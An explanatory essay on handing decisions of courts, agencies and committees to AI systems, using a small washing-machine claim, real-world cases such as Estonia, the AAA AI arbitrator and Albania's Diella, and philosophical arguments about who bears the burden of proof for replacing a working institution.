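# Giving the decisions of courts, agencies and committees to AI systems, and who must justify the change

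## What it means to hand an institution's decision to an AI system

Courts, public agencies and committees decide things for other people, such as who wins a lawsuit, who receives a benefit and which firm gets a public contract. Computers have long helped with the paperwork, but until recently they could not read a file of letters and reports and produce a reasoned result. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do that, at least in form, and some lawyers, officials and companies propose that AI systems take over part of this work. A *transfer* moves the power to decide a class of cases from a court, agency or committee to an AI system. In *assistance*, the system summarises, searches or drafts, and a human still decides. Public debate often confuses the two. A small dispute illustrates the difference and the range of arrangements in between.

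### One claim under four arrangements

A woman buys a washing machine for €480, and it stops working after seven months. The retailer refuses a refund because its technician found signs of overloading and the guarantee covers only "normal household use". She also uses the machine to wash sheets from a flat she lets to holidaymakers. She has an invoice, photographs and a letter from a second repairer who blames a faulty bearing. She files a small claim.

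Under *human decision with AI assistance*, a judge reads the file alongside a summary and a timeline prepared by an AI system. The judge decides whose technician to believe and what "household use" means. Courts already do some of this. Lauren Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes a review of American courts by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen of Stanford's RegLab, who found judges and their staff using language models to order events and search exhibits, but also to predict outcomes and supply legal analysis. A timeline leaves the whole question to the judge. Predictions and legal analysis are closer to the limit of assistance, because a judge who is given an answer to "does a holiday flat count as household use?" has little left to decide.

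Under *AI draft with human approval*, the system reads both sides' papers and writes a proposed judgment, which the judge may sign, edit or rewrite. The judge formally keeps the power to decide, but whether they keep it in practice depends on how carefully they check the draft. Human reviewers tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

The third arrangement is *automated determination with appeal to a human*, in which an AI system's decision takes effect unless someone challenges it. The system orders or refuses the refund, and either side may then ask for a judge. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat suggests that courts pilot this in minor cases where all parties consent, and says he would have accepted a "judge-bot" for his own traffic ticket. His ticket is an easy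 case, since he had little to lose and knew how to appeal. In the washing-machine case, the retailer has a legal department, while the buyer has €480 at stake and a job to go to, so the two sides may appeal at very different rates.

Under *automated determination with no human stage*, no person reads the repairer's letter. The system's order is final, or a challenge to it goes to a second run of the same system or to a different system.

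### What moves besides the outcome

These institutions do more than reach a result. They find facts, such as whether the drum was overloaded, and interpret existing rules. Many also make rules, as when a benefits agency issues guidance on what counts as income or a conference committee sets the criteria for accepting papers. They give reasons, so that the loser knows why she lost and an appeal body can check the work. Some of their decisions become precedents that later decision-makers follow, formally in the higher courts and by habit almost everywhere else. They also answer to an appeal court, a minister or the body that appointed the committee.

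| Function | Human decision with AI assistance | AI draft with human approval | Automated determination, appeal to a human | Automated determination, no human stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Human, partly from AI summaries | AI first; human may redo it | AI, except in appealed cases | AI |
| Interpreting rules | Human | AI proposes; human may rewrite | AI, except in appealed cases | AI |
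| Giving reasons | Human | AI writes; human signs | AI; human on appeal | AI |
| Setting precedents | Human | Human in form; AI wording may spread | Human, but only from appealed cases | The system's pattern of results |
| Making rules | Institution | Institution | Institution, plus whoever configures the system | Institution, plus whoever configures the system |
| Answering for the decision | The human who decides | The human who signs | The body that runs the system; the appeal judge for appealed cases | The body that runs the system |

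When an AI system takes over an institution's decisions, rule-making can move with them, and this is easy to miss. Suppose that one system handles 20,000 guarantee claims a year and reads "household use" narrowly in all of them. No legislature enacted that reading and no appeal court endorsed it, yet it works as a rule for every buyer in the country. Human judges would probably have disagreed on the point, which would have given someone a reason to appeal. If the narrow reading is wrong, the result is a *correlated error*, the same mistake repeated in many cases because one system, or copies of it, decides them all. Correcting it is also simpler than persuading a few hundred judges, since one change to the system's instructions may be enough. But whoever writes the instructions is then making rules, and this may be a ministry official or a supplier's engineer whom no party to the case has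 heard of.

### Where transfer stood in late 2026

No court system appears to have replaced its judges with an AI system. In most of the cases that people cite as exceptions, the AI system assists a human or writes a draft that a human approves.

Estonia is the best-known case. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) relayed a report in Wired that the Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a robot judge for small claims. The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the Wired article misleading and denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry did plan to automate the order-for-payment procedure, which covers around half of all civil cases and is handled by a single department of one courthouse. In this type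 of procedure, a creditor states a money claim and the court orders payment unless the debtor objects, in which case an ordinary lawsuit can follow.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026) describes a semi-automated Estonian procedure, as of March 2026, for claims of up to €8,000. The system automatically issues computer-generated orders based on information that the parties supply. This looks like the same procedure, and it is the closest to an automated determination in the courts discussed here. It still falls short of a robot judge, because issuing an order on an undisputed debt doesn't require weighing evidence. The washing-machine claim, in which two repairers contradict each other, would probably leave the automatic track at the retailer's first objection.

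China unveiled the newest platform in its courts' large AI programme in December 2024. According to the ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*, an official of the People's Court Press presented the platform as a "legal assistant of judges" that would classify legal information and lighten a rising caseload. An official's launch statement is weak evidence of how judges use the platform in practice. In the United States, Herbert Dixon, a retired judge of the District of Columbia's Superior Court, told the same magazine that judges routinely use AI to draft administrative orders and opinions. He does not expect AI to replace judges in the near future, and thinks replacement would begin with short proceedings on documents alone, where nobody has to judge a witness's credibility.

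Private arbitration has gone further. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes that parties have agreed to keep out of court, opened its "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction cases decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It has since added commercial cases of the same kind, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. The parties upload their arguments and evidence, the system summarises them, and each side corrects the summaries. A human arbitrator checks the list of issues and also comments on the system's analysis of each one. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing. Under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the award is due within five business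 days after the parties' deadline for feedback, and the AI system picks the human arbitrator from the Association's roster.

Both parties must consent specifically to the AI procedure. If the respondent refuses and the contract provides for arbitration with the Association, the case goes to ordinary human-run arbitration. The rules call the system's output a "preliminary decision", while the Association says on its public page that the tool does not decide cases and that a human always does. Both descriptions fit a procedure in which the AI drafts the award and a human approves it. But the parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged.

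There is little evidence yet of how well the tool works. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the tool had issued no awards as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The Association was already claiming time savings that start at 20–25 per cent and cost savings of 35–45 per cent, so those figures began as projections. The service is also not aimed at people like the woman with the washing machine, since filing a claim costs $2,500, several times what she paid for the machine.

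In public agencies, the pressure to transfer decisions to AI comes from volume. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gives the example of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The private insurers that run part of it already use algorithms to approve and deny coverage. The federal agency in charge has also started a scheme that pays vendors for using AI to reject "wasteful" treatment requests quickly. A reader's comment beneath the essay notes that the scheme covers six states and that a human clinician can review denials. Unlike parties to an AI-led arbitration, patients have not opted in to any of this, so agency programmes are a harder test of the case for transfer than arbitration is. The essay's summary is that people are "already being governed with AI" but will not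 be fully governed by it soon.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant, as an AI "minister" that would take over work done by the commissions that evaluate bids for public contracts. Dawn reported at the time that Diella was to take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Diella's legal role was more limited from the start. DW found that the presidential decree of 15 September appointing the cabinet did not name Diella, and that Article 2 made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama then said that his government was not delegating final decisions. The Albanian Government has stated that the "competent commission" will continue to make the final decision, with information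 from Diella.

AI was slow to take on even the supporting role. On 7 October 2026, more than a year after the announcement, ABC News Albania's *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported the economy minister's promise that procurement would start using AI that autumn. In November Rama presented a new procurement model in which AI is to analyse risk and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that he also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand.

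So Diella does not decide who wins a tender, but it could still shape the result. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that its purpose includes determining whether firms meet the requirements to bid. If so, the commission would choose only among the bids Diella had let through. The same newspaper reported in February 2026 that anti-corruption prosecutors had put the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of tender-rigging. The allegations are unproven in the reporting and do not concern Diella's output. But they bear on Rama's argument that technology has no friends to favour, because the people who build and configure it may have friends to favour.

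### The argument for transfer as a chain of claims

The case for a transfer therefore has to rest largely on argument and on evidence from narrower uses, though none of this shows that a transfer would be a mistake. The case depends on several claims, most of which must be true together. If eight independent claims each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, all eight would be true only about 43 per cent of the time. The claims below are not independent, and great savings might make up for a modest weakness elsewhere, so the figure only illustrates the risk of relying on one attractive claim. If a claim fails, a more limited use of AI may still be justified. For example, AI summaries may be worth having in a court where automated determinations are not.

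1. The proposer has met the *burden of proof*, meaning the duty to give sufficient reason for the change and to lose the argument if that reason fails. This supposes a *presumption* in favour of the existing institution, a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. It also supposes some *standard of proof*, which fixes how strong the reason must be. Someone who thinks that small-claims courts have earned no presumption will reject the starting point.

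2. The *present costs* are high, and nothing less drastic would reduce them as well. Present costs are the harm that the institution does now through delay, expense, error, inconsistency and cases never brought. The buyer who shrugs and pays for a new washing machine is among them. The claim fails if a simpler form and one more judge would have done the job.

3. The AI system decides this class of case at least as well as the people it would replace, taking into account how its errors cluster as well as how many it makes.

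4. People still receive whatever the institution owes them besides a correct result. Reasons and a chance to speak are the obvious candidates. Whether a human has to be the one listening is a matter of real dispute.

5. AI systems resemble human institutions in the respects that matter. Defenders of transfer often reply to worries about opaque or fallible machines that courts are opaque and fallible too. The reply works only if the things that make fallible courts tolerable, such as judges who disagree with one another and voters or superiors who can remove officials, have some counterpart on the machine side.

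6. Someone entitled to make the change has made it, within legal limits that vary by country. Otherwise the new decision-maker may lack *legitimacy*, the standing to make decisions that those affected have reason to accept as binding, however accurate it is.

7. Where the design relies on human approval or appeal, the humans really do review. A judge with four minutes for each draft, or an appeal that no consumer ever files, breaks this link without changing a word of the rules.

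8. The institution can test the transfer beforehand and undo it afterwards, at a price worth paying. *Switching costs* are what the change itself costs, including errors during its introduction and skills lost. *Reversibility* is how far, how fast and at what price the institution can go back. A court that has let its small-claims judges go, and in which nobody has decided a guarantee case for five years, may keep a legal right to return to human judging and have no one left to do it.

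## Who has to justify replacing a working institution

Suppose nobody can show whether an AI system would decide guarantee claims better or worse than a small-claims judge does. Most people would leave the judge in place. The classic statement of the rule behind this is in *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836) by Richard Whately, an English churchman and logician. Whately held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution, so whoever proposes to alter one bears the burden of proof. His reason was that a change "is not a good in itself", and the person who demands one should therefore show cause.

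Whately is willing to suppose that most institutions could be improved, and he warns against reading a presumption as a probability. The law presumes defendants innocent, but this doesn't mean that most of them are, and a court that took their innocence for granted would have to release them at once. Kauffeld (2002), in *The Ordinary Practice of Presuming and Presumption*, illustrates the difference with a ban on testing nuclear weapons. Where such a ban is in force, Whately's rule entitles people to treat it as satisfactory until someone shows otherwise, but not to conclude that it is even probably the best policy.

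Whately wants the proposer of a change to prove "not merely an actual inconvenience, but the possibility of a change for the better". A list of complaints about slow courts falls short of that, though the proposer doesn't have to prove that the change is certain to help. The burden covers only what changes. In Whately's example, the Protestant reformers had to give reasons for every practice they altered, but not for those they kept. Similarly, a ministry that automates the first decision and keeps the existing appeal to a judge has to defend only the automation.

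The presumption can shift over time. According to Whately, it was against Christianity when the religion was new and in favour of it once it was established. By the same rule, an AI system that has decided small claims for ten years is an existing institution, and people who want to bring back judges will have to justify the change. This is a good reason to examine closely any scheme that a government introduces as temporary.

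One presumption can also cancel another. Whately says a reformer can reply that every restriction is in itself an evil, so its defenders must show what greater evil it prevents. If the buyer of the washing machine and the retailer both want an AI system to settle their dispute, a rule that forbids it is a restriction, and the burden of proof moves to its supporters. A ministry that sends the buyer to the AI system without her consent cannot use this reply. AI-led arbitration, to which both sides consent, therefore needs less justification than the Medicare scheme.

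### What the burden amounts to

Whately largely leaves it to common sense which presumptions hold and how strong they are. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) gives a fuller account. It treats a presumption as a status attached to a claim, indicating that anyone who rejects the claim has the burden of proof. A presumption works locally, on one claim at one point in a dispute, whereas a global burden covers the whole case a party has to make. A ministry that wants to transfer decisions to an AI system carries the global burden. But if a judge replies that she can tell from a witness's manner whether he is lying, she makes a claim of her own, which the presumption in favour of existing courts does not prove.

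Godden and Walton add that the force of a presumption depends on its basis, which may be evidence, a moral reason or just the need for a procedure. Because presumptions can be defeated, rebutting one should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite. A defender of the courts who wants proof that an AI system will never do worse is therefore asking for too much.

John Stuart Mill described a demand of this kind in *On Liberty*, in a passage quoted by CNRS's *Burden of Proof*, an entry on argumentation from the French national research centre. Among the ancient Locrians, anyone who proposed a new law stood with a halter round his neck, and it was tightened at once if the assembly did not adopt the proposal. Mill thought that people who would treat benefactors this way cannot value the benefit much. He was writing about new truths, where his point is very strong, because listening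 to an opinion is a small burden. Transferring decisions to an AI system affects people whose claims are pending, so it's reasonable to ask for reasons first. Mill's objection would apply to that request only if no proposal could ever satisfy it.

Burdens of this kind may not exist outside a courtroom. Godden and Walton report Alfred Sidgwick's 1884 objection that rules about burdens need an authority behind them. Everyday argument has no such authority, and a presumption for existing institutions may be no more than an appeal to popular opinion. The CNRS entry supports him to some extent. It compares the burden of proof to inertia in physics, but notes that fashion reverses the burden, because novelty becomes a reason to buy and the person who declines has to explain why. A conference of court-technology suppliers and a conference of judges would probably disagree about who bears the burden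 for the same proposal.

In *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, Walker accuses Whately of exploiting this freedom himself. Whately excused his own church from proving the case for bishops and infant baptism because both were long established. But when others appealed to long-established tradition, he put the burden of proof on them, because the presumption now lay with scripture. Walker concludes that the system is arbitrary and serves to justify Whately's own religion. The inconsistency is hard to deny, and it's easy to repeat in a dispute about courts. A defender can claim the presumption by saying that the existing institution is the judge who now hears small claims, and a reformer can claim it by saying that the institution is the quick, cheap hearing that the legislature promised and the court no longer provides.

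Requiring both sides to give reasons solves part of the problem. Kauffeld points out that people often carry a burden of proof even when no presumption favours the other side. A committee told to investigate something must support whatever it recommends. A ministry that commissions a study of AI in small claims could apply the same rule, so that a recommendation to change nothing would also need supporting evidence. But the evidence may still not settle the matter, so a default is needed as well. Keeping the judge by default requires a better reason than that the judge was there first.

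### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

One such reason is that institutions work partly through knowledge that nobody has written down. The idea is most closely associated with Edmund Burke, who argued against the French revolutionaries in 1790 that long-lived institutions draw on more experience than any one generation can reason out. G. K. Chesterton illustrated it in *The Thing* (1929) with an example now called Chesterton's fence. A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses, but says he might allow it once the first reformer has worked out what the fence is for.

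In the washing-machine case, the official product of a hearing is an order for €480 or a refusal. But the judge may also ask a question that the buyer did not know was important, or a clerk may tell her that the second repairer should date his letter. The retailer's representative, seeing that she has turned up, may offer her €300 in the corridor. If nobody has recorded these things, they will be missing from the specification of the AI system, and probably from most of the written judgments it learned from. This is a strong reason to apply Chesterton's demand that reformers find out what a fence does before removing it. Someone could largely meet that demand by sitting in the court for a month and taking notes, and it gives no reason to keep a fence that turns out to do little.

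Some defenders of old institutions treat age itself as authority. Jeremy Bentham attacked them in his *Book of Fallacies*, and Sydney Smith restated the attack more readably in *Fallacies of Anti-Reformers*, a review of the book from the mid-1820s. They argue that although old people have more experience than their younger contemporaries, earlier generations had less than later ones, so the "wisdom of our ancestors" is the wisdom of the young and inexperienced. They challenge anyone who thinks the ancestors knew better to name the year. Smith adds that everything old was once new, including judges and juries, and imagines the alarm they caused when they were introduced.

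This is a good reply to someone who defends a procedure because it dates from the fifteenth century, but a weaker one to someone who defends a court that decided several hundred guarantee claims last year. That court's experience runs up to the present, while the AI system is new. Smith himself allows for a pause before changing an institution that people have thought important, which he calls "prudence and common-sense", but he objects to a pause that never ends. He also relates Bentham's attack on laws that claim to bind all later generations. That attack could count against some transfers, because a government that makes a transfer impossible to undo binds its successors in the way both men condemned.

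A more serious difficulty for Burke's argument is that an institution's survival shows it is useful only if something removes useless institutions. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, discuss the same problem in biology, where someone might argue that evolution has already set human traits at their best level. They answer that this holds only if conditions of life have not changed in relevant ways, the trade-offs are the same, evolution has had time to find the best value, and what evolution selects for is also what is good for people. The last condition is the hardest for a court to meet, because a procedure may survive because it suits judges, lawyers or the treasury. If claimants find a small-claims court useless, they stop coming, but the court stays open. A procedure's survival is thus fair evidence that it is useful to somebody, but not necessarily to claimants.

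### The price of changing

Switching also takes money and effort, even when the new arrangement is better. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States and the metric system. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but the burden of switching might outweigh the benefits. A court that introduces an AI system has to buy and test it, rewrite its rules, retrain its staff and put up with extra mistakes while people learn to use it.

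Bostrom and Ord think people tend to exaggerate the costs of making a change. In the case they care about, enhancing human intelligence, the cost comes once and the benefit is permanent. Software may need replacing before its savings have covered the cost of introducing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system costs €6 million to introduce and saves €50 on each of 20,000 claims a year. The court saves €1 million a year and gets its money back after six years. If the supplier withdraws the model after three years and the court has to start testing again, it may never get its money back.

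This is a sound reason for caution, but people can estimate this disadvantage like any other. Once they have included it in the calculation, they have no reason to count it again as a general presumption against change.

### Keeping what already has value

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a reason to keep what exists that would hold even if change took no money or effort and everyone knew that the replacement was better. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it, and they can also value it because of its special relation to them. Cohen considers more briefly the idea that people should accept some things as given.

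It is unclear how much weight this bias should carry. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the bias "non-absolute". Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version of the essay in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with other truths.

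Other philosophers dispute the principle itself. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that Cohen's imaginary cases do not favour his view over ordinary theories of value, then constructs one that does, at least for readers who share his attitude. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers a more modest version in which only one sub-type of value gives a reason to conserve. On that version, the fact that an institution exists and is useful would not be enough to give a reason to keep it.

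Even if Cohen is right about cathedrals and old friends, it's uncertain whether the argument applies to courts. Some people value the jury this way, or a local bench on which their neighbours sit, but hardly anyone can feel this about the Estonian procedure for undisputed debts. Bushnell (2022) raises the further problem that people are apt to value the same institution differently because their practices conflict. A judge may love the courthouse where she has worked for thirty years, while the buyer may remember losing a day's pay there. If the ministry keeps a worse procedure out of respect for its particular value, the buyer is worse off because of the judge's attachment. So Cohen's argument probably does little to defend a small-claims list or a benefits office, though it may do a good deal to defend jury trial.

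### The reversal test, tried on a court

People may also defend an arrangement simply because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with good service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they already had, as did 58.3 per cent of the group with poor service. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose the other's service. People used to a slow court may likewise come to think its speed is about right.

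The reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias. If a critic opposes both increasing and reducing a quantity that a reform would change, the critic has to explain why neither would improve matters. A critic who can't explain this is open to the suspicion of bias. A quantity can take many values, and there are very few from which a small increase and a small decrease would both make things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

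For a court, the time a judge spends on each claim is a better quantity to test than the share of claims an AI system decides, because in most courts that share is zero and cannot fall. Suppose that a judge spends 40 minutes on each claim, and that a reform would cut this to 10 by leaving most of the work to an AI system. A critic says that 10 minutes is too short. If she thinks 70 would be better, and wants the ministry to hire more judges, she passes the test, because she wants a change in the other direction. If she thinks 70 would be a waste, she has to explain why 40 is right. It may well be that nobody chose 40 minutes, and that it is just the judges' available time divided by the number of claims.

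The test can also favor the defender. Suppose two judges reading the same file would reach different results in one case out of five, and an AI system would bring this rate close to zero. Few people would want the rate to rise to two in five. But the defender can explain why zero might also be bad, since disagreement between judges brings questions like "household use" before a higher court. The best rate may therefore be above zero, though this doesn't show that it is one in five.

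Neither result determines who should decide the claims. A critic who no longer defends the 40 minutes might accept shorter forms, or AI summaries for the judge. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for large changes, and replacing the judge is one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, goes further and argues that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational, partly for reasons like Cohen's. If so, a critic can fail the test without having made a mistake.

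Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the *double reversal test*, to account for transition costs. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent treatment offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would then want to damage people's brains to restore the original level of intelligence. So, they argue, the treatment would probably have been good even without the poison.

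Similarly, suppose the number of claims in a court doubles, and the court introduces automated determinations to keep waiting times where they were. When the number of claims later falls back, waiting times become shorter than they ever were. Probably no one would remove the system to bring back the old delay, but it doesn't follow that the court should have introduced it without the surge. Say the switch involves a one-time loss of 10 units, and the system brings a gain of 15 during the surge and another 6 in the ordinary years afterwards. Introducing it for the surge is sensible, and so is keeping it afterwards, since the loss is already in the past and the court still gains 6. Introducing it in ordinary times would have meant losing 10 to gain 6. The double test therefore gives the wrong answer when the main loss from a change comes at the start, as it often does with a new system in a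 court.

### When "working" is the point in dispute

Defenders call the present court a *working* institution, but a reformer may deny that it works. Whately's presumption applies either way, because it covers every existing institution. But two of the three reasons behind the presumption are weaker if the court works badly. If most people with a good claim avoid the court, its survival isn't evidence of hidden wisdom, and there is less value in it to conserve. Only the third reason, the costs of switching, stays as strong as before.

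The defender can't show that the court works by pointing out that nobody complains. Smith repeats Bentham's reply to the argument that nobody complains and therefore nobody suffers, which is that on this principle no one would put a parapet on a bridge until enough people had fallen off. The buyer who never files her claim doesn't complain about the court either. The reformer still has to show, with figures on delay, cost and error, that courts fail people like her.

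If the figures are bad, the presumption in favour of the court weakens, but this does not create a presumption in favour of the AI system. The reformer still has to show that a transfer is better than less drastic remedies. People often skip this step and go from "the court is failing" to "the AI system should have the job", as if there were no other options.

A related difficulty arises when the court can't stay as it is. Bostrom and Ord distinguish two meanings of the status quo, the present level of something and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two usually coincide, but they differ if AI tools make claims so easy to write that the number of claims doubles. Keeping the same judges and rules then means accepting a much longer queue. The fair comparison is between forecasts of the court in five years with and without a transfer of decisions to AI. A defender of the court who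 compares the AI system with the court of five years ago is applying the presumption in favor of a working institution to one that no longer exists.

Changing circumstances can also be a reason to wait. Smith ridicules the official who says "wait a little", and answers that the best day to remove a nuisance is the day someone first proposes it. This assumes that the remedy will be no better later. If a court turns down an AI system this year, a more capable one may be available next year, and by then other courts may have found the first one's faults. Smith's suspicion is still justified, since an official can say the same thing every year. An official arguing honestly for waiting would name the result that would end the wait, such as a certain error rate in a trial run.

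### How sure is sure enough

So far the burden has been something that a person either carries or doesn't. It's more useful to ask how sure the proposer has to be, and a little arithmetic gives an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the AI system is better than the court. Let *G* be the gain if it is better and *L* the loss if it is worse, both in the same unit. On average, a transfer brings *p* × *G* in gains and (1 − *p*) × *L* in losses. The gains are larger only if

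*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. At that probability, the expected gain (0.8 × 10 = 8) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40 = 8). If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so the AI system only has to be more likely than not to be better. A civil court applies a similar standard when it decides the washing-machine claim on the balance of probabilities, because wrongly refusing the buyer €480 is about as bad as wrongly awarding it to her.

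The general idea fits what Bostrom and Ord write about risk. In their view, uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harm of a change is greater than the expected benefit.

| View of the stakes | *G* | *L* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repeat across many claims and stay hidden | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Gain and loss are about equal | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| The court notices errors quickly and switches back | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
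| Errors stay hidden, but the present court is failing badly | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |

Suppose a judge and an engineer read the same trial results and both put the probability that the system is better at 0.7. The judge is thinking of a misreading of "household use" that affects thousands of buyers before anyone notices, so she puts *L* at 40 and wants a probability of 0.8. The engineer expects to find such an error within a week and correct it with one change to the instructions, so he puts *L* at 5 and needs only 0.33. They will probably argue about who has the burden of proof, but they agree about the evidence and disagree about the size of the loss. They would get further by asking how long such an error would go unnoticed and what it would take to correct. A dispute about whether the court is working is mostly a dispute about *G*, as the last row of the table illustrates.

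The grounds for the presumption can also be included in this calculation. Unwritten knowledge is a reason to lower *p*, since the AI system may lack something that nobody thought to test. Switching costs, *S*, raise the threshold to (*L* + *S*) / (*L* + *G*) if *G* and *L* do not already include them. With a gain of 10, a loss of 40 and a switching cost of 5, the proposer needs a probability of 0.9. If *S* equals *G*, the threshold reaches 1 and no amount of evidence is enough. Someone who accepts Cohen's view can also add an amount for the value of keeping the present court, but would have to say how large it is, which Cohen did not.

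The formula is rough, and some of what it omits could change the answer. It compares only two options, but a small trial, or AI summaries for a human judge, might be better than either. It adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them, although the ministry may save the money while buyers suffer the errors. If buyers have a right to a hearing by a person, the formula can count violating that right only as one more loss, which a large enough saving could outweigh. Bostrom and Ord also consider only consequences, and leave open the possibility that moral constraints apply as well.

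A threshold of 0.8 for *p* is of little use if the only available figure is the supplier's opinion of its own product. The supplier and the ministry can run tests and look at the results, but the buyer of a washing machine cannot. If the proposer loses when the evidence is missing, the people who can produce it have an incentive to do so. This is perhaps the best practical reason for placing the burden on the proposer, and it would hold even in a country where nobody respected the existing court.

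## What the present institution costs, and how much that should count

Governments publish figures on their courts' delays, so a proposer already has some of the evidence needed. Keeping the judge is also a choice, and it harms people who wait a year for a decision or give up. This is probably the strongest premise in the case for transferring decisions to AI, because it concerns what courts do now and requires no forecast about AI. A critic who rejects an AI system because it might harm people also has to consider the people the present court already harms.

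### Who waits, and for how long

The county court hears most civil claims in England and Wales. Rose (2026) reported in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* that small claims reaching trial between April and June 2026 had taken a median of 41 weeks. The mean was 48.5 weeks, still around nine weeks longer than just before the pandemic. The court also received 571,250 new claims, the most in any quarter since the Ministry of Justice began publishing the figures in 2009. In this court, the buyer of the washing machine could expect to wait most of a year for a trial over her €480.

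Most claims, however, never reach trial. In the same quarter defendants contested 82,000 claims, and 12,000 went to trial, according to the Law Gazette. Of the 368,000 judgments, 94 per cent were default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't respond. A proposer who multiplies 41 weeks by 571,250 claims is therefore greatly exaggerating the delay. The ministry thinks that claims over parking on private land probably drove the increase, so we can learn little from the record about people like the buyer.

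The wait is worse in employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers. They had 70,000 open claims by single claimants in June 2026, according to official figures in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Employment Tribunal Delays* (2026). In the previous three months they had received 14,000 such claims and disposed of 6,100. At that rate they would need almost three years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another claim.

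The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, rose from 34,184 cases in June 2019 to 78,329 in June 2025, The Independent reported. It reached a record 80,203 at the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026) reports that 21,002 of those cases had been open for a year or more.

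The UK Supreme Court judge Lord Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, put the backlog in Brazil's courts at about 80 million cases. How long people wait depends on how fast the courts work. Briggs also cited a study in which Brazilian judges made an average of nine decisions per working day. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, give Brazil eight judges per 100,000 people, or roughly 17,000 judges for a population of some 210 million. If each works 220 days a year, they make about 33 million decisions a year, so the backlog is nearly two and a half years' work.

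### Claims that nobody files

Court backlogs don't include people who never bring a claim. Briggs reviewed the civil courts of England and Wales in 2016 and concluded that their main weakness was very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much for the sums involved, and people who sued risked having to pay the other side's costs if they lost.

Employment tribunals offer some indirect evidence that fees keep people from bringing claims. They charged fees until July 2017, when the Supreme Court declared the fees unlawful, and Lewis Silkin notes that the backlog has increased steadily since then. However, a backlog also grows when tribunals hear fewer cases.

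For someone who would otherwise give up, the alternative to an AI system's decision is no decision, which makes the case for transfer stronger than it appears from the figures on delay. But defendants give up too, as the default judgments show. Some owe the money and have no defence, while others may have a good defence and not know how to present it. A system that made it easier to bring a claim but not to answer one would help the claimants who give up but not the defendants.

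### When the result depends on the judge

Besides being slow, courts can be inconsistent. Sir Robert Buckland, a British politician who has also sat as a part-time judge, cites a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, *Refugee Roulette*, in his paper *AI, Judges and Judgement*. In the study, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent.

If the two judges had similar cases, we can calculate a minimum for their errors. If 50 per cent of the applicants deserved asylum, the first judge got at least 45 per cent of her cases wrong, and the second at least 38 per cent. Whatever the correct rate is, these two figures add up to at least 83, so the judges were wrong in at least 41.5 per cent of their cases on average. They are an extreme pair, and one of them may have had weaker cases, but the cases would have to differ greatly to explain such a gap.

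Buckland also mentions the "hungry judge" study, in which Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that Israeli parole judges were more lenient after a meal. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break, which could produce much the same pattern even if hunger had no effect. Andreas Glöckner later argued from simulations that part of the effect could arise because favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. The study is therefore weak evidence for replacing judges. If the effect is real, scheduling more breaks would be a cheaper remedy.

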